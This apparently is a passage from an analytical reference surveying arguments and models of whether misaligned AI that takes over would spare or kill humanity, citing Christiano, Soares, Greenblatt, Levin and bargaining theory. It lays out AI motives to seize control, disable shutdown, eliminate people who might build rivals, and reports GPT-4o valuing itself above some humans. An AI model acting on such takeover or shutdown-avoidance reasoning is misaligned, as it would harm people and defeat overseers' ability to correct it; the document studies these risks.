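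Thompson's model probably describes the early years well. While chip plants depend on thousands of suppliers and their employees, an AI that killed or impoverished the workforce would destroy its own income. It would also have reason to keep its pollution low enough for people to keep working. This could postpone the first serious harm until the AI has built robots that can replace those workers. An estimator should therefore treat trade as a delay that ends when machines can run the whole supply chain.

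### Caring a little

Christiano's main hope is that the AI would care slightly about people. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on things they barely care about, including fictional characters and gods hardly anyone believes in. He thinks humanity gives more than a millionth of its resources to protecting what weaker creatures want.

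Humans are the only example we have of a very intelligent species, and they turned out slightly kind. Their preferences are a jumble, and Christiano expects an AI's to be a jumble too, so kindness has many chances to be among them. Very slight kindness also takes so few resources that neither evolution nor training would select strongly against it. He could accept odds as low as 50 percent that an AI would care a little, but not as low as 10 percent.

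Yudkowsky answers that human kindness came from a series of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favors, for example, and they used empathy to predict each other. Christiano thinks this list supports his own view. If ten separate causes each added some kindness, a species that lacked a few of them would still be somewhat kind. AIs have comparable causes, since they learn from the writing of fairly kind people and their training rewards them for being helpful.

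He finds one counterargument partly convincing. Evolution shaped our motives while we were still not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness lowered the AI's score, training could gradually remove it.

Soares thinks getting an AI to care a tiny bit is almost as hard as full alignment, but he worries less about how much it would care than about what it would care about. He says he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could turn them into wiser creatures that had learned the meaning of friendship. An AI with that attitude toward us would replace us with something that wasn't quite humanity. Soares compares it to people who set out to preserve nature, decide that wild animals suffer too much, and redesign the animals. He calls the result a facsimile, and he thinks an AI that replaced us with one would have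 killed us.

Christiano replies that ordinary people would try something else if they saw that the creatures they were helping hated the help. You don't need a theory of what people would want after long reflection to notice that they don't want you to kill them. Christiano seems to have the better argument on killing, but it is less convincing against gentler interference, where people might accept every step and end up as something they would never have agreed to become. Soares partly conceded in this exchange, moving toward the view that an AI might keep existing humans and warp them to suit itself. He put the chance of this at no less than 1 in 1,000.

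Oliver Habryka, who joined the same debate, doubts that the idea of "respecting weak creatures that already exist" would survive much thought. He compares it to duties toward the gods, which people stopped finding meaningful, rather than rejected, once they understood the world better. He suggests that an AI that thought for long enough might prefer to be kind to some idealized version of a human. Greenblatt objects that, by this reasoning, humans who thought for long enough would also let humanity die out to free up resources. He finds this implausible, and it does seem a strange prediction.

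### A little care may get no resources

An AI that cares slightly about people as they are may still give them nothing, and Greenblatt suggests a mundane reason in his Redwood Research notes. People and organizations hardly ever act on their smallest priorities, even ones that need few resources, because each takes some attention and has little to do with their other work. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion would probably be better than we are at acting on such priorities.

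A second reason is that the AI may not value things in proportion. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing all 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, the value of 8 million stars, so the reader thought it might slow its expansion to let people live.

The AI wouldn't delay for long. By Ord's figures, each year of delay loses 200 billion to 20 trillion stars, so giving up 8 million stars would allow a delay of only 13 seconds to 21 minutes (calculated for this reference). This AI cares about every person on Earth and would not kill them all to gain a thousand solar systems. Nearly everyone would still die, because even the fastest plausible evacuation takes far more than 21 minutes.

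### What trained models appear to value

We can now put some of these questions to actual AIs. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how language models trade one good against another. The researchers had models choose between outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives in a certain country or a certain individual's well-being. They fitted a curve for each good to these choices and used the curves to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model values as much as one life in another.

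GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued its own well-being above that of many humans, including an average middle-class American, and valued the well-being of other AIs above that of some people. A model might deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly, but still show that preference across many choices.

This is mild evidence for Christiano's view. Nobody set out to make GPT-4o value middle-class Americans at a particular rate relative to itself, yet it did, and the rate was above zero. GPT-4o looks more like a mind with accidental preferences about people than like an indifferent one. But those preferences aren't comforting, because an AI that ranks AIs above people could like humans slightly and still give their land to something it likes better.

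This evidence is limited. The model was choosing between sentences, with nothing at stake, and was much weaker than any superintelligence. The researchers also assumed the shape of the curve, in which each doubling of a good adds the same amount of value. The curve therefore isn't evidence that an AI would value galaxies that way, though it would be good news if it did.

### Someone else might pay

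An AI that doesn't care about us at all might still spare us if it expected a reward from someone who does. This idea has three common versions.

First, an AI spreading through space may eventually meet alien civilizations, and some of them might pay for living humans or for recordings of human brains. Soares finds the sale of brain recordings plausible, and Yudkowsky sometimes mentions that people might be stored and sold to aliens a billion years later. The main objection is that the aliens' kindness would have to be oddly specific. They would have to mind human extinction so much that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for it. They might also be content with the recordings, which don't require a habitable Earth. Since the nearest expanding civilization is probably at least 100 million light-years away, only an extremely patient AI would take the payment into account.

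The second is the chance that the AI is living in a simulation. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, builds a plan on this. If we one day build a friendly superintelligence and spread across the universe, we should run many realistic simulations of civilizations like ours at the moment when an AI takes over. A simulated AI that promptly binds itself to leave people alive and free on Earth would get ten real planets, while any other would get, at best, a computer to run on. An AI that has just taken over our world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it has a selfish reason to leave people alive and free.

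If the AI loses one planet by sparing people and the reward is ten, it should spare them whenever it puts the chance of being in such a simulation above 1 in 11. The delay may make its loss much larger than one planet, but Matolcsi thinks enough people would pledge something like a ten-millionth of humanity's future resources to make up for that loss.

The plan works only if humanity is likely enough to succeed. If the AI simply compares the worlds where humans won with the worlds where it won, it must lose less from a month's delay in the second group than it gains from humanity's pledge in the first. With a pledge of one ten-millionth, humanity's chance of success must be at least about 1 in 6,000 (calculated for this reference). Many people would consider that condition easy to meet.

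Soares doubts that survivors elsewhere could pay for our rescue. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every chance event splits the world into branches, and the people who could rescue us live in branches where things went better. Soares suspects that our success or failure is already largely settled. If a good outcome would take 75 lucky coin flips from here, he says, the survivors could hardly buy one star for the losers with everything they owned. His arithmetic is right, since 2⁻⁷⁵ of the reachable universe is between a fortieth of a star and about three stars. Matolcsi answers that the survivors needn't have branched off today. They could come from any civilization similar enough to ours to think of the same plan, including one that split from ours 200 years ago. Soares replies that these more distant survivors would have a huge number of doomed worlds to rescue, and would be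 bidding against AIs elsewhere that want our AI to make something for them instead.

Other critics questioned the simulations. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that wins can also run simulations, in which ruthless young AIs get everything they want. It could run many more of them if it was always likely to win. Wei Dai, who devised one of the decision theories in this debate, argued that nothing we promise today will bind our descendants, who will no longer be in danger and may prefer to keep the planets. Another commenter replied that a young AI wouldn't know what they will decide either, so it would put the chance that they go through with the plan at about half, which is still enough for the plan to work. Matolcsi himself says the plan could fail simply because the AI doesn't take arguments about simulations seriously.

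The third version, cooperation with distant agents, requires no contact or simulation. In a large enough universe, other minds that reason much as the AI does are making similar choices. If it ignores the wishes of weak creatures, it should expect those minds to do the same, and some of the creatures they ignore may want what it wants. By being slightly generous, it gets evidence that the others are too. Proponents call this evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. Christiano considers such arguments quite strong when the amounts at stake are small.

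Soares says that ECL has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely. His general objection, which is easier to assess, is that an AI that wants paperclips cooperates only when doing so leads to more paperclips, so it will be generous only if the others' generosity depends on its own. If they would be generous anyway, it can take the benefits and still use the Earth. People on Earth can't read the AI's mind well enough to make such a bargain with it themselves.

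None of these three incentives seems safe to count on, but dismissing them all would be just as rash. Greenblatt notes that even if nearly everyone out there has better uses for their resources, it could be enough if a tiny fraction of those beings used a modest share of theirs.

### Greenblatt's numbers

Greenblatt is one of the few people to put probabilities on this step. Assuming that misaligned AIs have taken over, he thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from slight care or from outside incentives. He puts the chance that a small motive isn't enough at around 20 percent, because the AIs are impatient, are racing against rivals, or never get around to it. The chance that they have such a motive and that it is enough is therefore 0.85 times 0.8, or 68 percent, which he rounds to about 70.

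He also sees about a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. To account for this, he lowers the 20 percent to 15, which raises the result to 72 percent.

The reader who proposed the points for people and stars followed the same reasoning but got very different numbers. That reader gave 1 percent to the AI caring about people, 1 percent to deals with humans in luckier branches, and 5 to 10 percent to various aliens. After applying Greenblatt's 20 percent chance of failure, the total is only 6 to 10 percent. So nearly all of the disagreement is about whether any motive exists, and at most a little is about whether a small one would be enough.

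Greenblatt doesn't say how much of his 85 percent comes from care, so we can't use it for an AI that is exactly indifferent. We can use the reader's figures, which count care separately at 1 percent. Without that 1 percent, and with the same 20 percent chance of failure, they give an exactly indifferent AI about a 5 to 9 percent chance of sparing people. Nearly all of that chance depends on what aliens might want.

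## Look for reasons to remove humans before their resources are needed

An AI could have reason to kill people long before it needed their land or sunlight, because people can interfere with it. The dates we get from waste heat and solar collectors are therefore upper bounds on when an AI that keeps growing and has no reason to spare anyone would harm people.

Those dates also count from the moment when people can no longer intervene. People are most dangerous to an AI just before then, while they can still switch it off, so an AI that kills for strategic reasons may do so before the count starts.

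MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe people out. Two concern resources: it would take things that people need to live, and its industry could make Earth uninhabitable, perhaps within a few months. The third is competition for control, which would apply even if resources were unlimited.

### A motive that needs no shortage

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that gains no resources at all by turning on people. It earns a reward r at every time step for as long as it runs, and it values a reward one step later at γ times as much. People shut it down with probability p at each step. If it cooperates forever, its expected reward is

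r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

It can instead seize control at a one-time cost C and run undisturbed from the next step on, which is worth

γr / (1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and p at 1 percent, cooperating is worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r − C. The AI therefore seizes control if C is less than about 49r, or 49 steps' worth of reward. The amount of resources in the asteroids doesn't affect this choice, because r is the same before and after the AI seizes control.

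The result is sensitive to the risk of shutdown and to the AI's patience. If the risk is 0.1 percent a step, the AI accepts a penalty of only 8 steps' reward for seizing control. At 0.01 percent, it cooperates even if there is no penalty, because it would lose a step's reward while seizing control. An impatient AI, with γ at 0.9, cooperates even when the risk is 1 percent (all calculated for this reference from Saklakov's formulas).

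Saklakov assumes that an attempt always succeeds, which is hard to reconcile with people being able to shut the AI down at any moment. If failure means shutdown, the AI in the main example needs about a 51 percent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if trying has no other downside. People can do this calculation too, and if they see that the AI would gain by seizing control, they have reason to shut it down first. This raises p and gives the AI more reason to act soon.

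But an AI could seize control without killing anyone. In this model, disabling an off-switch could be enough. Once p is zero, the motive is gone, so an AI that has already won needs some other reason to fear people.

### People might build a rival

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that an AI might kill humans before it needs their resources because a civilization that has just built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and that one might be a real opponent. He thinks killing people would be easier than protecting everything the AI builds against whatever they came up with next, or watching them closely enough to stop them.

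Carl Shulman replied in the discussion of that essay that watching people would take very few resources. The AI could assign each human several superintelligent guards, who could also serve as caretakers and run the local machinery. Ten guards per person, each using 100 watts, as much as a human body, would need 8 terawatts in all, or 2 parts in 10¹⁴ of the Sun's output. A trillionth of the Sun's output would power about 480 guards for every person alive (calculated for this reference). Christiano likewise thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion while spending far less than a trillionth of its resources.

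This reply is much stronger for an AI with a lot of industry than for one with little. Eight terawatts is 40 percent of all the power humanity uses now, but less than a tenth of a percent of what industry would use by the time it had warmed the Earth by 6 degrees. An AI that had just taken over might not have enough power for so many guards. It could manage with fewer if it watched only the chip plants or removed them. One commenter doubted that "8 billion cavemen" could build a rival superintelligence, but added that most people depend on global supply chains and might die without them.

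Shulman's point shows that an AI's fear of a rival need not outweigh even a slight wish to keep people alive. But an exactly indifferent AI would still have reason to kill everyone if doing so once took fewer resources than guarding them forever.

The power to do damage can also protect people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between humans and an AI that neither needs them nor cares about them. In the model, the AI leaves people better off than they were before AI only if they can destroy a larger share of its output than the share of resources they need. People do the damage only if bargaining fails, so the AI can avoid it by leaving them enough. But people might build a rival however well the AI treated them. An AI therefore has reason to cooperate with people if that would prevent the damage, and to remove them if nothing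 else would. Mohseni expects the damage people can do to shrink relative to the AI's output, which would weaken both reasons as the AI grows.

### War between AIs

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. To win, the AIs might have to develop fast or take resources from people.

An AI with rivals can fall far behind by sparing the Earth, even if it never stops growing. Suppose there are two equal rivals whose heat is beginning to matter, and one moves its growth into space. If industry takes twice as long to double there, that AI completes only 3.1 doublings while its rival completes the 6.2 that Earth still has room for. If both then grow in space at the same rate, the AI that moved first ends up with about a tenth of their combined industry (calculated for this reference). Its share is the same whether industry doubles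 in a month or a year.

What people own would also matter more in a war, especially an early one. If two AIs each control 5 terawatts of industry and people control 10, an AI that seized all the human industry would outweigh its rival three to one. If the AIs' industry had first doubled ten times while people's stayed the same, seizing it would give an advantage of only 0.2 percent. A war could therefore endanger people right away, rather than after the nine doublings peaceful industry would need to warm the Earth by 6 degrees.

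The usual reply is that intelligent rivals would bargain. War destroys things both sides want, so both should prefer to agree in advance on roughly the division the war would have produced. Soares also doubts that there would be long fights over resources, but his reason is that he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly.

Bargaining can fail when one side is getting stronger and can't credibly commit to keeping a deal later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions the theory that Germany's fear of a rising Russia was a major cause of the First World War. If Russia had been able to bind itself not to expand its influence, Germany might have had better alternatives to fighting. AIs might be able to bind themselves in ways that states can't. But such a commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans can't undo it, so people would have to give up some control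 to make peace between AIs more likely. AIs might also make commitments that conflict with each other.

Peace between AIs would not be enough to protect people. One reader of Soares's essay pointed out that AIs could agree on how to split the universe and the gains from dismantling the biosphere, but "forget to include humanity in negotiations". Another compared them to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still conquered everyone else. Both are right that bargaining removes only the urgency of getting rid of humans. If the AIs are indifferent and keep growing, a settlement would at most let people survive until their resources are needed.

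### An AI that might lose

In notes published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to be sure of taking over without doing so. An AI with only partial power would still be slightly threatened by people, and might improve its odds of keeping that power by killing most of them. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Christiano agrees that this is plausible for weak AIs, but considers it negligible for very powerful ones.

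Even a small gain in safety could matter a great deal to the AI. Suppose killing most people would raise its chance of keeping power from 99.9 percent to 99.99 percent. On average, it would gain 0.09 percent of everything it could ever reach, which is 54 million times what a patient AI loses by delaying its expansion for a month (calculated for this reference). An AI that cared enough about people to slow its industry for them might therefore still kill them to secure its power. Greenblatt makes the same point without the numbers, arguing that a tiny motive to spare people could be enough to save them from industrial growth, but probably not from a takeover.

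But killing people could also lower the AI's chances of gaining power. Greenblatt observes that coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for those who carry them out. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AIs gain almost nothing by killing people at the end, and doing it earlier would have risked a stronger response when they were gaining power anyway. Living people might also be useful allies during a transition.

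Critics in the Redwood Research discussion answered that coup leaders hold back because they fear sanctions and want people to rule over, and that neither reason applies to an AI. That weakens the comparison with coups, but an AI that still depended on human workers would have a more practical reason to hold back. It would probably stop needing those workers at about the same time it stopped having much to fear from people.

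The number of AIs also matters. Mass killing might be a bad plan for nearly every AI in this position, but a single exception would be enough. If ten AIs each had an independent 5 percent chance of being in a situation where mass killing was a good plan, the chance that at least one was would be about 40 percent. A commenter objected that only the strength of the leading AI matters. That would be true if the leader could stop the others, but a leader that strong would probably have little to fear from people.

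### Would people fight back?

Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, thinks either very few people would die or nearly everyone would. People who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately. They might defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, but if they didn't, it would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die and the rest to survive, Levin says, the AI would have to care enough about people to take control without killing them, but not enough to mind killing billions by accident afterward.

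Levin adds that societies tend to withstand a threat until their defenses suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic low until they are overwhelmed, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its interests calmly, since today's models tend to defy people during lapses into delusional or malicious behavior. An erratic AI might kill everyone even when this harmed its own interests or put it at risk.

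The argument about resistance depends on when people would resist. By the time industry had warmed the Earth by 6 degrees, it would be about 500 times as large as all human industry today. Guards might be enough to stop people who waited until then to fight. Resistance would be a serious threat only if people acted much earlier, on a forecast, and they have a poor record of uniting in response to forecasts. Even an AI with no concern for people could take control without killing them, if killing them would have made it more likely to fail.

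People might also end up on both sides. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AI systems declare themselves the new government, and a sizable minority of humans accept them. The AIs' supporters win the war that follows, in which a large part of humanity dies. The survivors live pleasantly until robots can run the economy without them, and then the AIs use them and the rest of the biosphere as building material and fuel. The scenario is fictional, but people could plausibly die this way, in two waves years apart. Levin would be right about how it ends, but the death toll between the two waves would be the partial one that Levin considers so unlikely.

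Levin also compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board. Only a small minority kill an intermediate share, such as 35 or 50 percent, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a force that kills only half the passengers.

By Levin's own figures, however, about half of all fatal accidents leave survivors. More importantly, everyone on an airliner crashes at the same moment in the same machine. Climate damage takes years, and the people facing it live in different places and have very different amounts of money. Famines, wars and epidemics seem closer comparisons, and they usually kill only some of the people exposed to them. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population.

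The heat limits give better support for Levin's conclusion, without assuming that anyone resists. Warming of 6 degrees could kill a great many people and leave others alive, and at 42 degrees nobody could live outdoors. Only about three doublings of industry separate the two. If the AI were equally likely to stop growing at any point in the 44 doublings between today's energy use and the Sun's whole output, it would stop between those two levels about 7 percent of the time, earlier about 20 percent and later about 73 percent (calculated for this reference, for an AI that stays on Earth until it passes the range). An AI that never stopped growing would pass through the range, so a partial death toll would not be the final one.

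### The estimates side by side

| Estimate by | Assuming that | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AIs take over | everyone dies within 300 years | about 25 percent |
| Greenblatt | AIs take over | the share of people who die, on average | about 50 percent |
| Levin | AIs take over | the share of people who die, on average | about 89 percent |
| Christiano | AIs take over | billions of people die | about 50 percent |
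| Yudkowsky and Soares | people rush to build AI smarter than themselves | everyone dies | "overwhelmingly" likely |

The last row comes from *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Unlike the other rows, it also covers the chance that AIs take over at all.

Greenblatt's average death toll of 50 percent reflects a 25 percent chance of extinction and his expectation that about 35 percent of people die in the other cases. An even chance that everyone dies, or a certainty that half do, would give the same average. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI alters their minds beyond recognition without their informed consent. He doesn't count it as a takeover if AIs gain power through deals with humans and largely keep those deals.

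Levin seems much more pessimistic than Greenblatt, but most of the gap may come from what each of them treats as a takeover. Across all futures, including those without one, Levin gives a 29 percent chance to extinction or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo. Another 8 percent goes to outcomes in which AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and 63 percent to outcomes in which it kills fewer than 1 percent. We get Levin's 89 percent if takeovers make up exactly the first two groups and an average of half the people die in the second:

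(29 + 8 × ½) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89 percent

On this reading, no takeover kills fewer than 1 percent of people. Greenblatt thinks a takeover might kill almost nobody. If 29 of Levin's 63 points went to takeovers of that kind, the average death toll after a takeover would fall to 50 percent, the same as Greenblatt's, with no other number changed.

Greenblatt disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether the AI would have any reason to give up resources to spare people. He agrees that everyone would die if AIs had effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive. His figures are much lower because he considers such a motive likely.

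A difference of ten points doesn't mean much, because Greenblatt's own estimates have shifted by about that much or more. In the 2023 discussion of Soares's essay, he first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, then lowered it to about 20 percent. In his notes, he gave a 15 percent chance that industrial growth alone would cause extinction. After publishing them, he raised this to about 25 percent for something "effectively like extinction". If his other figures stay the same, his total for extinction rises to about a third.

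Greenblatt and Christiano give almost the same number for different reasons, and the timing of the deaths depends more on the reasons than on the number. In Greenblatt's notes, industrial growth accounts for about 30 of the 50 percentage points of expected deaths, so most of the deaths would come around the dates estimated from heat and sunlight. Christiano ranks war between AIs first and killing by weak AIs second. If he is right, most of the deaths would probably come years earlier, while plenty of desert was still empty and Mercury was untouched.

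## Test whether the conflict can be put off indefinitely

If people survive the takeover and any war between AIs, they still have to live beside an AI that keeps growing. Some writers think it must eventually take their land and sunlight, while others think this can be put off indefinitely.

The argument that conflict is inevitable is that an indifferent AI with an open-ended want can keep building machines until it has worked every site that yields more resources than working it uses up. Because the supply of sites is finite, the AI eventually gets to ours. The argument doesn't require the AI to be hostile or in a hurry. Its weak point is that it doesn't establish when this would happen, which could be in fifty years or fifty billion.

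The opposite claim comes in two versions. In the first, people need so little that the AI keeps finding better things to do than take it. In the second, people and the AI reach an agreement that holds because the AI would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Neither version requires the delay to last forever. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, so a delay of that length would be as good as permanent for anyone who stayed here.

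### Two economies that drift apart

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, an essay posted online in 2025, predicts that a superintelligence would split the economy in two. The superintelligence would work too fast for people to take part and deal in goods they couldn't understand, much as a medieval peasant couldn't have understood cryptocurrency mining. It would also move to places people hardly use, such as orbital platforms, the deep ocean and asteroids. People would go back to trading crafts, care work, art and food with each other, and their descendants might feel that superintelligence had never happened. On this view, the greatest danger is forcing the AI to stay in the human economy, where it would have to compete for things people need.

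One reader asked how people would survive the transition, since the AI might blot out the Sun for "a year or ten" to get the computing power to work out how to do without the Earth. The author agreed that survival isn't guaranteed, and concluded that people should avoid building a superintelligence, since they would gain little from one that left and might die before it did. The separation would also end if people built another superintelligence to serve them, because the one that had left would treat it as a threat.

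Another reader raised the more damaging objection that resources in space are harder to reach from Earth than local ones, and that people have needed more farming and strip-mining, not less, to satisfy their higher wants. The essay infers that an AI with strange wants would use strange resources, but its own comparison suggests otherwise. A peasant couldn't have understood cryptocurrency, but would certainly have noticed the power stations it runs on. Making a hyperwaffle, whatever that is, also takes energy and gives off heat.

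The author replied that many organisms have survived even our most brutal farming, and that people should aim to be as adaptable. But most of those organisms are small and breed fast. Eight billion people would find it harder, because they are large mammals that live on grain.

According to the essay, separation would fail if the AI ran short of resources before it had developed alternatives, needed something that exists only where people live, or had goals that required the things people value. The author thinks all three are unlikely. But an early shortage seems close to certain to me, because the factories, ports and chip plants an AI would start with are all on Earth.

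*What Would Power-Seeking, Misaligned AGI Actually Do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory and similarly concludes that a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people or deliberately avoid them. But its argument is about agents that have some power over each other. Animals often avoid a fight because it would injure both sides, and an AI that people can no longer stop doesn't have that reason to avoid one.

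### What last place in line is worth

The separation essay also argues that because Earth has only 0.0003 percent of the solar system's mass, people need only be "marginally harder to disassemble" than the rest to be left until last, which would delay the conflict. The figure is correct, and we can calculate how long the delay would be.

Suppose the AI has used one Earth's mass of other material and keeps doubling the total it has used. The planets, moons and asteroids together have about 447 times the Earth's mass, so it uses them up after 8.8 doublings. Including the Sun raises the supply to about 333,000 Earth masses, which lasts 18.3 doublings.

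| If doubling takes | Last place buys, without the Sun | With the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 months | 18 months |
| 1 year | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10 years | 88 years | 180 years |
| 30 years | 260 years | 550 years |

Taking humans' resources last would delay the conflict by a billion years only if each of the 18 doublings took 55 million years (calculated for this reference). Needing less wouldn't help people, because the conflict begins when the AI has used everything else, and that date is practically the same whether people hold a planet or a single island.

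An AI that relied on sunlight might not be able to keep doubling at a steady rate while it lifted gas out of the giant planets and the Sun, but fusion would remove this limit. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift about 350,000 kilograms out of Jupiter.

But Earth wouldn't naturally be last. Its material takes only slightly more energy to lift than that of Venus, and much less than that of any giant planet. An AI that took the easiest material first would therefore reach Earth after the other rocky bodies but before the giant planets. People would have to make Earth nearly 30 times harder to take apart to move it behind Jupiter, and 3,000 times harder to move it behind the Sun. The essay suggests making Earth's resources harder to extract, or those elsewhere easier. Building up industry in space early might draw some growth off the planet, but making Earth 30 times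 harder to mine would mean obstructing an AI that, by assumption, people can't stop.

The calculation also covers only rock, but people depend on the surface. Industry on the ground would warm the Earth by 6 degrees after about nine doublings from today. If everything people have built so far weighs about a trillion tonnes, the AI would need about 32 doublings to use its first Earth mass of material. Even if the AI uses the Earth's rock last, that helps people only if it has already spared the surface for more than twenty doublings.

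### After the solar system is full

The best argument that the AI would use the Earth last is that spreading to other stars would give it more sites to use first. As long as better sites became available faster than the AI could build machines to work them, it would never get to the Earth.

The speed of light rules this out. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) models a civilization that wants as many resources as possible as a sphere expanding at a constant speed. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so resources grow at most with the cube of time. A sphere with a radius of R light-years that expands at the speed of light adds 3/R of its volume in a year. Exponential growth at a rate of r a year therefore has to end at

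R = 3/r

*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) calculated that human population growth of about 1 percent a year would hit this limit at a radius of roughly 230 to 330 light-years, between the years 2900 and 3400. Nachtrieb and Smith call the same barrier the Asimov Limit. Machines would hit it much closer to Earth. For industry that doubles every 30 years, the limit is 130 light-years. If it doubles every year, the limit is 4.3 light-years, about the distance to the nearest star, and if it doubles every month, a third of a light-year (calculated for this reference). At the growth rates machines might reach, exponential growth would practically end with the solar system.

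Growth then continues, but each doubling takes longer. The sphere's volume doubles when its age increases by 26 percent, so an AI that has expanded at nearly the speed of light for 1,000 years needs another 260 years to double what it has, and after a million years it needs another 260,000. Our galaxy's disc is some 100,000 light-years across, so, as *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) points out, nobody could use up the galaxy in less than 100,000 years.

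A limit on exponential growth would not necessarily protect humans. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) reports that McInnes, who named this limit the "light cage", expected a civilization that hit it either to collapse or to agree on a permanent check on growth. An AI that foresaw the limit might plan a steady state from the start, but it would have no need to stop growing before it had used the Earth. Industry on the ground could also ruin the climate long before growth reached the limit.

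*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes a civilization that grows freely at its frontier and levels off its growth in the interior, wherever resources run short. By then hardly anything is left to take, so the Earth would survive as a home for people in the interior only if someone had deliberately excluded it. The paper also suggests that fast-expanding civilizations would probably win out over restrained ones, as they have on Earth.

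Slower growth at the frontier also gives the AI more reason to use whatever is left in the solar system. Once the AI has used everything here but the Earth, it can still build machines as fast as before, but it can reach new sites only as fast as its probes travel. The machines already here have no better work left, and the next nearest unused planet after the Earth is four light-years away. For a bigger computer whose parts must exchange signals quickly, rock around other stars is a poor substitute. Sending a kilogram here at a tenth of the speed of light takes about 7 million times as much energy as lifting one off the Earth, not counting the energy needed to stop it (calculated for this reference).

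### Promises from a party that is getting stronger

An agreement could protect people even if being last in line to lose their resources doesn't. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?* uses two imaginary countries to explain why we might expect one. If Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville, both do better by dividing what they want roughly 80 to 20 than by fighting and destroying part of it.

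But Strongland may be stronger next year, which raises the same commitment problem that could keep rival AIs from making peace. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains when this problem leads to a war both sides would rather avoid.

For a small example, suppose that people and an AI divide 1 unit of resources every year, and that both value a unit next year at 0.9 units now, which makes the whole future worth 10 units. A war costs each side 1 unit, and the winner takes everything from then on. The AI has a 30 percent chance of winning this year and an 80 percent chance in any later year. (The formulas are Fearon's and the numbers are only an illustration.)

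If war starts now, people can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 units and the AI 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. A permanent division of 65 to 35 would give them 6.5 and 3.5, so both would prefer it to war. But from next year, people could expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 unit from a war. They would then accept as little as a tenth of each year's resources, and the AI would have no reason to offer more. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, peace would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 units to them, so they fight now for an expected 6.

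Neither side has misjudged the other's strength or motives. As Fearon stresses, the weakening side doesn't attack because it expects an attack, but because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In general, it attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the stronger-growing side's chances of winning now and later, C is what the war costs the weakening side, and δ is the present value of a unit next year. In the example, the left side is 0.42 and the right side 0.01.

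Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects unusually large shifts of power between people and AI because AI improves predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gains abilities suddenly, and may come to improve itself. Goldstein also cites Fearon's later argument that rational parties may be able to avoid war if power shifts gradually. But people could then concede a little every year, never have enough reason to fight, and still end up with nothing.

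Some deals cause the shift in power that undermines them. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, which give a military advantage to whoever holds them, and Powell (2006) shows that the same basic mechanism drives such cases and Fearon's preventive wars. A treaty based on the separation proposal would have this flaw. People would keep the Earth, and the AI would get the rest of the solar system, with about two billion times as much sunlight as the Earth receives. People would then have no way to hold the AI to the treaty.

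People have more leverage before an AI becomes more capable and independent. In a two-period version of Mohseni's bargaining model, they can halt that transition after the first period. If they don't, the two sides bargain again under the new balance of power. But people may not know how capable the AI has become, so they could miss the chance to halt it.

### The case for a settlement

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, thinks a deal is more likely than a war. He points out that economists' models of war already assume that the parties care nothing for each other, and the models still usually predict compromise. He therefore sees no special reason to expect war with an AI because it has different values or is much stronger. But he doesn't consider a deal certain, and he puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 percent, assuming AI transforms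 the world this century.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that people and AIs could make billions of small trades. Courts can enforce trades of that size, but they couldn't enforce a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a suit. In the long run, the trades could be worth more to both sides than a victory that ended them.

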